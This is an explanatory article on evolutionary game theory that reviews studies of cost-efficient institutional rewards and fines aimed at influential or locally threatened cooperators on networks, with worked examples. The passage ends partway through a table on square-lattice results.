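# Cost-efficient incentives targeted at influential players in networks

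## The problem: paying some players on a network so that others follow

Research on cost-efficient incentives in networks is part of evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population whose members copy others who do well. An institution, meaning a decision-maker outside the game, wants more of some behaviour and can pay players who show it. It cannot pay everyone forever, so it has to decide whom to pay and when to stop. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023) gives the example of a wildlife organisation that wants to preserve biodiversity in a region. A bigger intervention costs more, but after a weak one the original problem may return, and the organisation then has to pay again.

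The player with the most connections is an obvious candidate for payment, since more people can see and copy that player. It is hard to tell by intuition whether paying that player saves money, so most of the research uses computer simulations in which players on a network play a simple game with their neighbours and then copy whoever earned more. The payments are usually meant to encourage cooperation, though in some studies they are meant to encourage fair offers or safe technology development instead.

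### The game and the copying

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Cooperation raises what the two earn together, as Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, explain, yet each player does better individually by defecting. Most of the network studies use a simplified version with a single adjustable number, b, which lies between 1 and 2 and measures the temptation to defect:

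| A player who... | earns, if the other cooperates | earns, if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| defects | b | 0 |

Researchers call this the weak prisoner's dilemma because both choices earn nothing against a defector. Cimpeanu and colleagues knew that cooperation already does rather well in this version on networks with hubs, but they used it so that they could compare their results with earlier work on other networks.

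In each round, a player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them, and its score is the sum of its earnings from each neighbour. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours scores 3 and a defector with three cooperating neighbours scores 3b, however many defecting neighbours they also have.

Then the players copy. Under the simpler rule, which goes back to Martin Nowak and Robert May, each player takes over the behaviour of the highest scorer nearby. Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, describe the original form of this rule, in which players also count their own score, and replace it with one that leaves room for mistakes. A player picks one neighbour at random and copies that neighbour with a probability that depends on the gap between their scores:

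probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^((own score − neighbour's score) / K))

This is the Fermi rule. K is the noise level, and the larger it is, the more often players copy somebody who earned less. Some papers write β for 1/K and call it the intensity of selection. When two players have equal scores, the probability that one copies the other is one half.

With K = 0.1, the value Cimpeanu and colleagues use, a cooperator who scored 1 and compares itself with a defector who scored 1.8 has an exponent of −8 and becomes a defector with a probability of 0.9997. If an institution adds 1 to the cooperator's score, the exponent becomes +2 and the probability drops to 0.12. If the defector is instead the one making the comparison, it switches to cooperation with a probability of 0.88. A modest payment can thus reverse the direction of copying between two players. With a payment of 0.5, the cooperator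 would still switch about 95 times out of 100.

### Who has how many neighbours

A player's degree is its number of connections, and a hub is a player whose degree is far above the average. Clustering measures how often two of a player's neighbours are connected to each other. For example, three neighbours form three pairs, and if only one of those pairs is connected, the clustering around that player is one third.

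On a square lattice, each player has four neighbours, so nobody is a hub. The edges usually wrap around so that players at the border also have four. To study players with unequal numbers of neighbours, researchers grow networks instead.

Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, start with a few players and add newcomers one at a time. Each newcomer makes m connections, choosing each partner with a probability proportional to that partner's degree, so players who already have many connections gain more. A player who joined at step s has about m√(t/s) connections by step t. With m = 2 and 5,000 steps, a player who joined at step 50 has about 20 connections, and one who joined at step 1,250 has about 4. The share of players with degree k falls roughly as 1/k³, so players with twice the degree are about eight times rarer. Networks with such a long tail are called scale-free,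 and Barabási and Albert found similar tails, with somewhat different exponents, in film actors' collaborations, web links and scientific citations.

In real social networks, friends of friends are often friends, but Barabási-Albert (BA) networks have little of this clustering. The model of Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin (DMS) adds it by having each newcomer pick an existing connection at random and link to the players at both ends, which creates a triangle. Because the connection is picked at random, a player with ten connections is ten times as likely to gain a newcomer as a player with one, so well-connected players keep their advantage. *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* (Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2022) reports that DMS networks have the same degree distribution as BA networks.

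With m = 2, BA and DMS networks both have an average of four connections per player, like the lattice, so comparisons are fairly clean. A BA network differs from the lattice mainly in how unequally connections are spread among players, and from a DMS network mainly in clustering.

### Cooperation that nobody pays for

Networks with hubs can sustain a good deal of cooperation without an institution. Masuda explains why in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*. A hub plays many games and collects a high total score, so its neighbours copy it. If the hub cooperates, its neighbours become cooperators and it earns still more. If it defects, its neighbours become defectors, leaving it nobody to exploit, and its score falls until a neighbour with a modest score overtakes it. Cooperation therefore lasts longer at hubs than defection does.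 This reduces what an institution can gain from incentives. If nine in ten players would cooperate anyway, even a perfect incentive can change the behaviour of only the remaining tenth.

The argument depends on adding up earnings. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, compared this absolute payoff with the degree-normalised payoff, which is the same sum divided by the player's number of connections. They used a mixture of the two,

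α × total + (1 − α) × total / degree,

and moved α from 1 down to 0. With absolute payoffs cooperators dominated over the whole range of b. With fully normalised payoffs they all but died out once b exceeded 1.2, much as on networks where everyone has the same degree. The copying also changed direction, and players with few connections began to pass their behaviour on to the hubs.

Which version is more realistic depends on how much connections cost to maintain. Dividing by degree amounts to assuming that they cost something, as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) points out. Masuda charged players for each connection directly and found that a fee of about a quarter of the reward for mutual cooperation was enough to end the hubs' lead. Plenty of real relationships must cost more than that.

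Two other papers give reason to be wary of the favourable baseline. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, found conditions in which tight groups of cooperators protect cooperation better than hubs do, and in which unequal degrees hinder it. Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, cite an experiment in which real people played a prisoner's dilemma and networks with unequal degrees did not promote cooperation. The baseline therefore depends on a particular model, in which earnings are summed and players imitate success. The targeting studies mostly adopt that model, so their estimates of what payments can add depend on its assumptions.

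### The payment and the three rules

In each round, after the players have added up their scores and before they copy, the institution adds a payment θ to the score of every player who qualifies. Each payment costs the institution θ, so the total cost is θ times the number of payments to all players over all rounds. Cimpeanu and colleagues leave aside the question of who funds the budget, which is a separate dilemma.

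The institution pays only players who already cooperate. The payments make these players less likely to switch to defection and more likely to be copied. The institution relies on imitation to convert defectors. The studies compare three rules for choosing which cooperators to pay.

- Under the population-wide rule (POP in the papers) the institution pays every cooperator whenever cooperators make up no more than a set share of the whole population, and otherwise pays nobody. A government that steps in only when the economy as a whole looks bad enough works in this way.
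- Under the neighbourhood rule (NEB, earlier LC) the institution pays a cooperator when the share of that player's neighbours who cooperate is at or below a threshold. Programmes for deprived districts are the everyday counterpart.
- Under the influence rule (NI) the institution pays a cooperator only if the player is central enough in the network, much as a company hires people with a large following to advertise its products.

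The definition of "central enough" varies between studies. Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019), in *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks*, divide a player's degree by the largest degree in the network and pay cooperators who meet a cut-off. In the 2022 fairness study, Cimpeanu and colleagues divide degree by n − 1, the largest number of neighbours possible among n players, then rank the players and make a top share of them eligible. They also try eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to connections with players who are themselves central. A threshold of 1 therefore limits payment to the best-connected cooperators in the 2019 study, but makes every player with the desired behaviour eligible in the fairness study.

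### Seven players

A small network shows how the rules differ. Ada has four neighbours, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve. The only other neighbouring pairs are Ben and Cleo, Eve and Finn, and Finn and Gus. Ada, Ben, Cleo and Finn cooperate, while Dan, Eve and Gus defect. With b = 1.8, Ada, Ben and Cleo score 2 each, Finn scores 0, and Dan and Gus score 1.8 each. Eve scores 3.6 by exploiting both Ada and Finn.

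Suppose that each player copies the strategy of the highest-scoring player they can see, counting themselves. Without payments, Ada copies Eve after the first round. Ben, Cleo and Dan copy Ada after the second, and then no one cooperates.

Now suppose the institution pays θ = 2. Four of the seven players cooperate, or 57 per cent, which is below the population-wide threshold of 60 per cent, so all four receive money under that rule. The neighbourhood threshold is 50 per cent. Ada and Finn qualify because half of Ada's neighbours cooperate and none of Finn's do, but Ben and Cleo get nothing because all their neighbours cooperate. The influence rule requires at least three quarters of the largest degree, and only Ada has enough connections.

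| Rule | Players who receive θ in round 1 | Cost of round 1 | Cost of later rounds | Cooperators in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-wide | Ada, Ben, Cleo, Finn | 8 | 0 | 5 of 7 |
| Neighbourhood | Ada, Finn | 4 | 4, 2, 2, then 0 | 7 of 7 |
| Influence | Ada | 2 | 2 in every round | 5 of 7 |

Ada's payment is decisive in all three cases. It raises her score to 4, above Eve's 3.6, so Ada keeps cooperating and Eve starts to. From then on, Ada earns 4 from the game alone and no longer needs the payment. She still receives it under the influence rule, because the rule doesn't depend on whether the payment makes a difference. An institution that stopped after one round would have spent 2 and kept the same five cooperators.

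Finn copies Eve's defection in the first round, the same round in which Eve switches to cooperation, and no payment to Ada can influence Finn and Gus at the end of the chain. The neighbourhood rule can, because it pays cooperators who are next to defectors. It pays Eve and Gus in the second round, Eve alone in the third, and Finn in the fourth. After that everybody cooperates and the payments stop, at a total of 12.

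The same rule can also fail badly. With a threshold of 25 per cent, only Finn qualifies at the start, and the first round costs 2 instead of 4. But Ada then copies Eve, and most of the network follows. The network ends up in a loop in which Gus cooperates, Finn switches back and forth, and the institution pays Gus 2 every second round without end. Cimpeanu and colleagues found similar expensive cycles in networks of thousands of players. An example with seven hand-picked players can't show which rule is best in general, but it does show that the cost of one round is a poor guide to the total.

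### More cooperation or less spending

The institution wants to get as much cooperation as possible while spending as little as possible. Usually no choice does best on both, so most studies set a minimum level of the desired behaviour and look for the cheapest combination of rule, threshold and payment that reaches it.

The best policy can depend on the minimum number of cooperators the institution requires. If five out of seven are enough, the population-wide rule achieves this in the example for 8, so spending 12 under the neighbourhood rule is too much. If all seven must cooperate, the neighbourhood rule is the only one of the three settings that achieves this, so its cost doesn't affect the choice. If more players than the minimum would cooperate without payment, the cheapest policy is to pay nobody.

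Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, argue that the goal should be social welfare, for which both other aims are stand-ins. They define it as everything the players receive minus everything the institution spends. When each unit spent adds exactly one unit to a player's payoff, the payments cancel out, and welfare is what the players earn from the game. In the example, the seven players together earn 14 per round when all cooperate and 11.8 when Finn and Gus defect, so the more expensive neighbourhood rule has the better outcome by this measure. Earlier targeting studies mostly considered only cooperation and cost.

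### What the institution has to know

Every rule pays only cooperators, so the institution must be able to recognise the cooperators it might pay. For the population-wide rule, it also needs to know their overall share of the population. For the influence rule, it needs each player's degree, or number of connections, and Cimpeanu and colleagues remark that on a social network a person's number of friends is practically free information. The neighbourhood rule demands the most information, because the institution has to keep observing the behaviour of the people around each cooperator as it changes. It can then add an influence condition without any further observation. The simulations' cost totals include payments but not the cost of gathering information, so in practice the neighbourhood rule would cost more than they suggest, by an amount that depends on the setting.

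## 2014: dividing a fixed budget according to connections

In the seven-player example, the institution chose whom to pay, and its spending followed from that choice. Chen and Perc (2014), in *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments*, fixed the spending in advance and varied how the institution divides it. The institution can give every cooperator the same amount, give more to those with many connections, or give more to those with few. Most earlier work had assumed equal shares, which Chen and Perc argued ignores how much players on a social network differ in influence. They also tested the same three divisions with fines for defectors instead of rewards.

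### A game in overlapping groups

The players in this model play the public goods game in groups. Each cooperator pays 1 into a common pot, and defectors pay nothing. The pot is then multiplied by r, the enhancement factor, and shared equally among all members, including defectors. In a group of five with r = 2, a player who pays in 1 adds 2 to the pot and gets 0.4 back. That player has a net loss of 0.6, while each of the other four gains 0.4.

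Each player is at the centre of one group, made up of that player and its neighbours. A player with k connections therefore belongs to k + 1 groups, its own and one around each neighbour, and it behaves the same way in all of them. A cooperator with 20 connections, for example, contributes to 21 groups. Chen and Perc used BA networks of 1,000 to 10,000 players, who copied each other by the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, and averaged their results over 100 random starts.

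In each round the institution can spend (k + 1)δ in a group, where k is the number of neighbours of the player at its centre. The group has k + 1 members, so δ is the budget per member. If everybody cooperated, they would contribute k + 1 in total, and the institution could refund a fraction δ of that, or half at δ = 0.5.

### The exponent α

A cooperator's reward from a group depends on its own degree and on the degrees of the other cooperators there:

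reward = group budget × (own degree)^α / (sum of degree^α over all cooperators in the group)

When α = 0, all cooperators in the group get the same amount. A positive α gives more to cooperators with many connections, and a negative α gives more to those with few.

For example, in a group of five with r = 2 and δ = 0.3, the institution has 1.5 to hand out. The central player and one of its four neighbours defect. The other three neighbours cooperate, one with 10 connections and two with 2 each. The pot of 3 doubles to 6, and each of the five players receives 1.2.

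| α | Reward, degree 10 | Reward, degree 2 (each) | Net earnings, degree 10 | Net earnings, degree 2 (each) | Net earnings, defectors (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.41 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 1.20 |

With equal shares, all three cooperators earn less in this group than the defectors. At α = 1, the best-connected cooperator earns more than the defectors, but the other two cooperators receive less than they would with equal shares. The best-connected cooperator also plays in ten other groups, where other players can copy it, while the other two play in only two other groups each. Favouring hubs is attractive for this reason, but most players on a scale-free network have few connections, and they need to keep cooperating too.

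"Equal" here means equal within each group. If everyone cooperated, a player with 10 connections would collect δ from 11 groups and a player with 2 connections would collect it from 3, so hubs receive far more in total even at α = 0.

The same formula divides fines among defectors. If the institution spent the 1.5 on fines in equal shares, the two defectors would lose 0.75 each, whereas the three cooperators would have gained only 0.5 each from rewards. As cooperation spreads, the fine per defector grows and the reward per cooperator shrinks. A lone defector in this group would lose the full 1.5.

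*Promotion of cooperation induced by nonuniform payoff allocation* (2010) had already used the exponent α to set players' earnings from the public good, with no institution involved. Cooperation on a scale-free network was highest at one value of α. *Enhancement of cooperation by giving high-degree neighbors more help* (2018) also reports an optimal α, for a game in which cooperators weight the help they give each neighbour by that neighbour's degree.

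### Four cases

Chen and Perc compared rewards with fines, and did so with both absolute and degree-normalised payoffs. The best split differed from case to case:

| Incentive | Payoffs | Severe dilemma (r = 1) | More productive cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | absolute | equal shares at intermediate δ, such as 0.5; more for hubs at high δ | more for hubs at r = 2, for example at δ = 0.3 |
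| Punishment | absolute | equal shares at intermediate δ, such as 0.5; any split at high δ | heavier fines for hubs at r = 2, for example at δ = 0.3 |
| Reward | normalised | more for hubs at intermediate δ; equal shares at high δ | more for hubs at r = 2 and r = 3 if δ is high |
| Punishment | normalised | equal shares at intermediate δ | lighter fines for hubs at r = 3, in a narrow band of intermediate δ |

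If the budget is small enough, the split makes no difference. With absolute payoffs and rewards at r = 1, defectors took over whenever δ was below 0.2, whatever α was. A budget of 0.2 per member gives a group of five just enough to refund one cooperator.

### Why rewards should sometimes be equal

To explain the results, Chen and Perc tracked the earnings of cooperators and defectors separately for players of low, middle and high degree. They also recorded which of these positions cooperators took over as time passed.

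At r = 1 and δ = 0.5, equal rewards meant that cooperators earned more than defectors with the same number of connections, at every level of connectedness, and cooperators then took over the whole network. When the institution favoured hubs, cooperators with many or a middling number of connections still earned more than comparable defectors, but cooperators with few connections earned less. The rich hubs converted some of the players with few connections around them, and cooperators became the majority, but defectors never disappeared. Favouring players with few connections worked worst. Cooperators with few connections did well but didn't earn enough to spread their behaviour, and defectors held most of the network.

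With r = 2 and a smaller budget, δ = 0.3, favouring hubs no longer left this gap. Small cooperators still trailed small defectors in the early rounds. Once cooperators had taken over all the hubs, the pots around the hubs were full enough that small cooperators earned about as much as small defectors. Returns from the game thus gave small cooperators the support that had to come from the institution's budget at r = 1, and cooperation spread to everyone.

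In the severe case, r = 1, the pot doesn't grow. Five players who each contribute 1 each get 1 back, so a population of cooperators earns no more from the game than a population of defectors. Measured by social welfare as Nguyen and colleagues define it, the institution would have no reason to step in. Yet with absolute payoffs, equal shares have an advantage only in this setting, and it is gone at r = 2. Chen and Perc tried no value in between, so the point at which giving hubs larger shares starts to work better could lie close to r = 1 or well above it.

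Normalising payoffs somewhat strengthens the case for equal rewards, because equal shares keep their advantage at larger values of r, though over a smaller range of budgets. It also reverses the effect of budget size at r = 1. With absolute payoffs, the institution should share equally when the budget is intermediate and favour hubs when it is large, whereas with normalised payoffs it should do the opposite. Chen and Perc conclude that the best way to split rewards doesn't depend on normalisation. This is true of the general pattern and the mechanism behind it, but not of the budget size at which each split works best.

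It is an open question whether people would respond to such rewards. Perc and colleagues write in their 2017 review that societies use common pools to fund rewards far less than to fund punishment, and that empirical research on such rewards is lacking.

### Why fines are harder to aim

With absolute payoffs, fines at first appear to mirror rewards. At r = 1 and δ = 0.5, equal fines put cooperators ahead at every degree, and they took over completely. When the institution fined defectors with few connections more heavily, defectors took over the hubs and the middle-degree nodes, then spread from there and replaced cooperators at the low-degree nodes too.

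Heavier fines for hubs did just as badly at r = 1, because a hub pays into so many pots. If half the members of every group cooperate, a cooperator gets back 0.5 for each 1 it pays in. A cooperator with 2 connections pays into 3 pots and loses 1.5 in total, while one with 20 connections pays into 21 and loses 10.5. Fines leave a defecting hub even poorer than a cooperating one, but the cooperating hub still earns so little that its neighbours have little reason to copy it. Defectors with few connections pay hardly any fines. Defection spread first among these players, then to those with more connections and finally to the hubs, until everyone defected.

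Favouring hubs at r = 1 is therefore a much worse mistake with fines than with rewards. An institution that does so with rewards still gets a majority of cooperators, because the rewarded hubs earn enough for others to copy them, but the same budget spent on fines produces no cooperators.

The problem goes away at r = 2, because a cooperator breaks even in a group where half the members cooperate, and a cooperating hub profits from each of its groups where more than half do. With δ = 0.3, cooperators took over the hubs and spread from there, and they did this more effectively when a larger share of the fines fell on hub defectors.

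With normalised payoffs, small players (those with few connections) pass their behaviour on to hubs, as Szolnoki, Perc and Danku had found, and this reversal determines whom the institution should fine. At r = 3, small cooperators can earn a positive amount from the game, and if the institution concentrates its fines on small defectors, small cooperators may even have the highest normalised payoffs on the network. Cooperation then spreads among the small players and from them to the hubs. If the institution fines hub defectors instead, it spends most of the budget on a handful of players, and the many small defectors escape punishment and spread defection to the hubs.

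This last result holds only in a narrow range of budgets, and at r = 1 and r = 2 Chen and Perc found a range in which equal fines were best. It still casts doubt on their overall advice, which is to reward influential cooperators strongly and punish less connected defectors leniently. The advice on punishment fits their findings for absolute payoffs but contradicts their finding for normalised ones. An institution that wants to fine people according to their connections would first have to know whether those people copy whoever earns most in total or whoever earns most per connection, which may be hard to find out in practice. The choice of payoff also matters in models of AI development races.

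Punishment can also be concentrated on a basis other than degree. *Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons through Targeted Punishment* (2015) deals with societies in which defection is entrenched and the capacity to punish is so limited that equal fines for all defectors have no effect. A few initial punishers in such a society can bring about general cooperation if they concentrate on some defectors before others. Equal fines did work in Chen and Perc's severe case, but only because the budget was large enough to hurt every defector.

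### Cooperation bought and money saved

Because δ is fixed, Chen and Perc measure how much cooperation a given budget produces. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead judge their threshold rules by the cost of reaching a given level of cooperation.

At r = 1 and δ = 0.5, for example, equal rewards and equal fines both lead to full cooperation and so score the same. Once everyone cooperates, however, the rewards still cost half of all contributions in every round, while the fines cost nothing because nobody is left to fine.

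Chen later studied cost directly. In *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*, Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019) kept a group budget with equal shares but let its size change over time. Their population had no network, so anyone could meet anyone. They looked for the schedule that raises cooperation from 50 to 99 per cent of the population at the lowest cumulative cost. For groups of five with r = 3, the best schedule of rewards cost about 68.57 and the best schedule of fines about 7.79. Their measure squares the budget, which exaggerates the gap. In plain spending, rewards cost about three times as much as fines. The reward budget has to rise from 0.41 to 0.79 per member as the number of cooperators to pay grows, while the budget for fines can fall from 0.41 to 0.16.

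Punishment is usually cheaper than reward on networks, too. In *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attached the incentive to each game a player takes part in and found that the cheapest amount stays constant over time. At that amount, punishment costs less than reward if the initial share of cooperators is larger than the share of defectors the institution will tolerate at the end. For a target of 99 per cent cooperation, this means any initial share of cooperators above 1 per cent. The derivation assumes that everyone has the same number of connections and that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. Simulations on scale-free networks gave consistent results.

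Both cost studies give players with the same behaviour the same incentive regardless of degree, so they do not estimate how much an institution would save by favouring hubs. The 2014 study does not estimate this either, because its fixed budget makes the saving zero by construction.

### Facilitators on hubs

*Facilitators on networks reveal the optimal interplay between information exchange and reciprocity* (Szolnoki, Perc and Mobilia, 2014) used hubs quite differently. It replaced some players with "facilitators", who cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Facilitators never change, and nobody can copy them. They help cooperation because a cooperator earns something from a facilitator and a defector earns nothing.

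Placing facilitators on hubs sustained cooperation at higher severities in a two-player game on BA networks with an average of four connections. Severity ran from −1 to 1, and the game was a prisoner's dilemma at every value above zero. With facilitators on the best-connected 1 per cent of positions, nearly full cooperation lasted up to a severity of about 0.2, compared with about −0.15 without facilitators. This benefit was far from obvious in advance, because a facilitator on a hub displaces a player who might have become a cooperating hub and blocks the route by which behaviour spreads. These losses were small because players kept copying each other through the second tier of well-connected players.

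At 5 per cent the blockage was already noticeable. Some cooperators survived in the harshest games, but some defectors also survived in games where cooperation is plainly the better choice, because successful behaviour could no longer spread to everyone. When Szolnoki and colleagues placed facilitators at random, the blockage appeared only once they filled about half the network. Hubs were thus the most effective positions for a small number of facilitators, but larger numbers caused blockage sooner there than elsewhere. The model assigns no cost to facilitators, so it can't be used to compare the cost of this approach with that of rewards or fines.

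## 2015 to 2018: paying everyone or paying by neighbourhood when all have equal connections

Estimating what an institution saves by favouring hubs requires knowing what it would spend in a population without them. Between 2015 and 2018, The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and several co-authors worked this out for two kinds of population in which all players have the same number of connections. In a well-mixed population, everyone plays with everyone else, so the institution can react only to the total number of cooperators. On a square lattice, it can also react to how each player's neighbours behave.

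### When to stop paying

Han, Long Tran-Thanh and Nicholas Jennings outlined the well-mixed problem in a two-page conference paper in 2015. Han and Tran-Thanh treated it in full in *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* (2018). Their institution pays θ to every cooperator when there are at most t cooperators, and pays nobody when there are more. This is the population-wide rule with its threshold set as a number of cooperators. Earlier models of institutional rewards paid cooperators however many there were, which in a population of N players amounts to t = N − 1, the largest number of cooperators that still leaves one defector. Han and Tran-Thanh asked whether a lower t costs less. With a lower t, the institution avoids paying cooperators who could survive on their own, but defectors may return.

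The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player gains 2. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 2, whereas in the weak version the cooperator would lose nothing. The average defector earns 1 + 2/(N − 1) more than the average cooperator, however many players cooperate. This gap is 1.02 among 100 players and 2 among three.

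Players copy each other by the Fermi rule with intensity of selection β, and at most one player changes behaviour per step. Very rarely, a player switches at random. These switches are so rare that one behaviour has normally died out before the next switch happens, so the level of cooperation here means the share of time that the population spends with everyone cooperating. For 100 players, Han and Tran-Thanh's result comes down to

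time cooperating / time defecting = e^(β × (tθ − 101)).

The level of cooperation therefore depends on t and θ only through their product. For cooperation at least half the time, tθ must be at least 101, which is impossible with θ = 1 because t cannot exceed 99. With β = 0.1, 99 per cent cooperation requires a threshold t of at least 30 cooperators if θ = 5, but only 4 if θ = 40.

### Counting the steps

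Two policies with the same tθ can differ greatly in cost, because the cost depends on how long the population stays at each number of cooperators. Han and Tran-Thanh start with either a single cooperator among defectors or a single defector among cooperators, each with probability one half. They then follow the population until one behaviour has died out. Let n(1, i) be the expected number of steps with i cooperators after the first kind of start, and n(N − 1, i) the expected number after the second. A step with i cooperators costs iθ if i is at most t, and otherwise nothing. So

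expected total cost = ½ × Σ [n(1, i) + n(N − 1, i)] × iθ, summed over i from 1 to t.

The probabilities that i rises or falls by one determine the expected numbers of steps. If U is the matrix of these probabilities for all mixed populations and I is the identity matrix, the inverse of I − U contains every n.

The sum leaves out the time when everybody cooperates. The institution in this model stops paying once the last defector is gone, even under the rule called "always pay". That makes the rule look cheaper than in Chen and Perc's model, where rewards continued in every round after everybody was cooperating.

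### Three players

Three players are enough to show how the threshold affects the cost. A mixed population then has either one cooperator or two. In both cases it changes with probability 2/9 per step, so it stays the same for 4.5 steps on average.

Suppose the institution pays only a lone cooperator (t = 1), and pays it 4. The payment exceeds the defectors' advantage of 2, so the cooperator is 2 ahead. At β = 1, the next change is then a rise to two cooperators with probability 0.88. With two cooperators, the payment stops and defectors are 2 ahead, so the next change is a fall back to one cooperator, again with probability 0.88. The population moves back and forth between one and two cooperators, and the institution pays for about 19 steps before one behaviour dies out. At β = 0.1, both probabilities are only 0.55, so the back-and-forth ends sooner and the institution pays for about 5 steps.

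| Rule | θ | Level of cooperation, β = 0.1 | Expected cost, β = 0.1 | Level of cooperation, β = 1 | Expected cost, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a lone cooperator only (t = 1) | 4 | 50% | 20.0 | 50% | 75.5 |
| Always pay (t = 2) | 2 | 50% | 27.0 | 50% | 27.0 |
| Always pay (t = 2) | 4 | 60% | 54.4 | 98% | 49.1 |

Stopping early is the cheapest way to reach 50 per cent cooperation when selection is weak, but it is the most expensive of the three policies when selection is stronger. In that case, always paying 4 gives almost complete cooperation for less money.

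### A hundred players

With 100 players, Han and Tran-Thanh found the same dependence on the strength of selection. For β between 0.001 and 0.1, the cheapest threshold that reached the required level of cooperation was below N − 1, and a wide range of thresholds cost less than always paying. This range was wider when selection was weaker. At β = 1, always paying was cheapest.

They explain the saving by saying that cooperators can maintain their numbers by themselves once they make up about 90 per cent of the population. But defectors in this game earn 1.02 more than cooperators even then, so without payments the population can reach full cooperation only by luck. If the institution stops paying at 90 cooperators, a population that has just reached 91 has about a 6 per cent chance of getting to 100 before it falls back to 90 when β = 0.1. It can make many such attempts, so stopping may be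 worthwhile. At β = 1, the chance is about 1 in 15,000.

The saving depends on players often copying someone who earns less. Summarising this work in *Promoting Cooperation through External Interference*, Han, Tran-Thanh and colleagues remark that weak selection is abundant in nature but that researchers have mostly reported strong selection in social settings. If so, an institution dealing with people in a well-mixed population should usually keep paying until the last defector is gone. The noise level K = 0.1, common in the network studies, corresponds to β = 10, which is stronger selection still.

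### Later results on paying everyone

Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, replaced much of the simulation with proofs for the case where the institution always pays. For large populations, the expected total cost grows roughly as θ × N² × ln N, where θ is the individual payment and N is the population size. A small increase in θ can therefore add a great deal to the total.

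The smallest payment that reaches the target does not always give the lowest total cost. Duong and Han proved that a larger payment always raises the total cost when the intensity of selection, β, is below a critical value. Above that value, increasing the payment within a certain range lowers the total, because cooperators win sooner. In one of their examples, with three players, a benefit of 1.8, a cost of 1 and β = 10, the smallest payment that gives 70 per cent cooperation is about 1.94, at a total cost of 26.4. A payment of 2.16 gives more cooperation at a total cost of 25.6. The critical value is about 5.75 in this example and about 3.04 with 50 players.

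They also compared rewards with fines of the same size, θ. Rewards cost less if θ is smaller than the defectors' advantage, and fines cost less if it is larger. When θ is small, defectors still have an advantage and the population spends more of its time with few cooperators, so there are few players to reward and many to fine. When θ is large, the opposite is true. If selection is weak enough that the smallest sufficient incentive is also the cheapest, rewards are better for targets below 50 per cent cooperation and fines for targets above it. Most institutions presumably want more than 50 per cent, so this agrees with Wang and colleagues' results favouring punishment.

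An institution could also reward cooperators while they are few, then switch to fining defectors once defectors are few. *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (2023) analyses such combinations and finds a similar critical intensity, according to *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2024).

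The 2024 paper returns to Han and Tran-Thanh's threshold and solves the case t = 1 exactly. In that case, a larger payment always increases the expected total cost, at any intensity of selection, so a more generous payment no longer saves money. If the payment exceeds the defectors' advantage, the cost grows without limit as selection becomes stronger. In the three-player example at β = 5, paying only a lone cooperator would cost about 198,000, while always paying 2 would still cost 27.

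Duong and colleagues also question the assumption that a new cooperator and a new defector are equally likely to start the process. The assumption is reasonable over an intermediate period, but in the long run, when a population cooperates 98 per cent of the time, the invader will nearly always be a defector, so the two starts should have very different weights. The cost formula is therefore better for comparing policies over one episode than for setting a permanent budget.

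Nguyen and colleagues kept the same well-mixed model but maximised social welfare. Their result is hard to use as advice because they count welfare only over the steps in which both behaviours are present. A policy that keeps both behaviours present for longer can score higher than one that quickly gets everyone to cooperate, since the earnings of a fully cooperative population don't count. When each unit spent adds one unit to a player's payoff, the best payment by this measure is just above the defectors' advantage, where the two behaviours do almost equally well. When each unit spent adds more than one unit, a larger payment always gives higher welfare.

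### The square lattice

In a well-mixed population, every cooperator faces the same mix of opponents, so an institution has no reason to pay one and not another. On a lattice, everyone has four neighbours, but some cooperators live among cooperators and others among defectors, which gives the institution a reason to choose between them. In *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (2018), Han, Lynch and colleagues tested whether the institution can save money by using these differences to decide whom to pay.

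Han and colleagues placed 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 lattice, each equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector. The players played the weak prisoner's dilemma, mostly with b = 1.8. They copied the highest scorer nearby and never switched strategy at random. Each simulation ran for 200 rounds, and the results were averaged over 50 further rounds. This was repeated for 50 random starts.

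The institution used either the population-wide rule or the neighbourhood rule, whose threshold was a number of cooperating neighbours. It paid every cooperator when the neighbourhood threshold was 4 or the population-wide threshold was 100 per cent.

| Whom the institution pays | θ | What happens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperators, while their share is well below 100% | 4.5 | Cooperation rises and falls in cycles | Stops and restarts |
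| All cooperators, whatever their share | 4.5 | Everyone soon cooperates | Rises until the last defector is gone |
| Cooperators with at most 1 or 2 cooperating neighbours | 5.5 | Cooperators and defectors coexist | Continues in every round |
| Cooperators with at most 3 cooperating neighbours | 5.5 | Everyone soon cooperates | Falls to zero |

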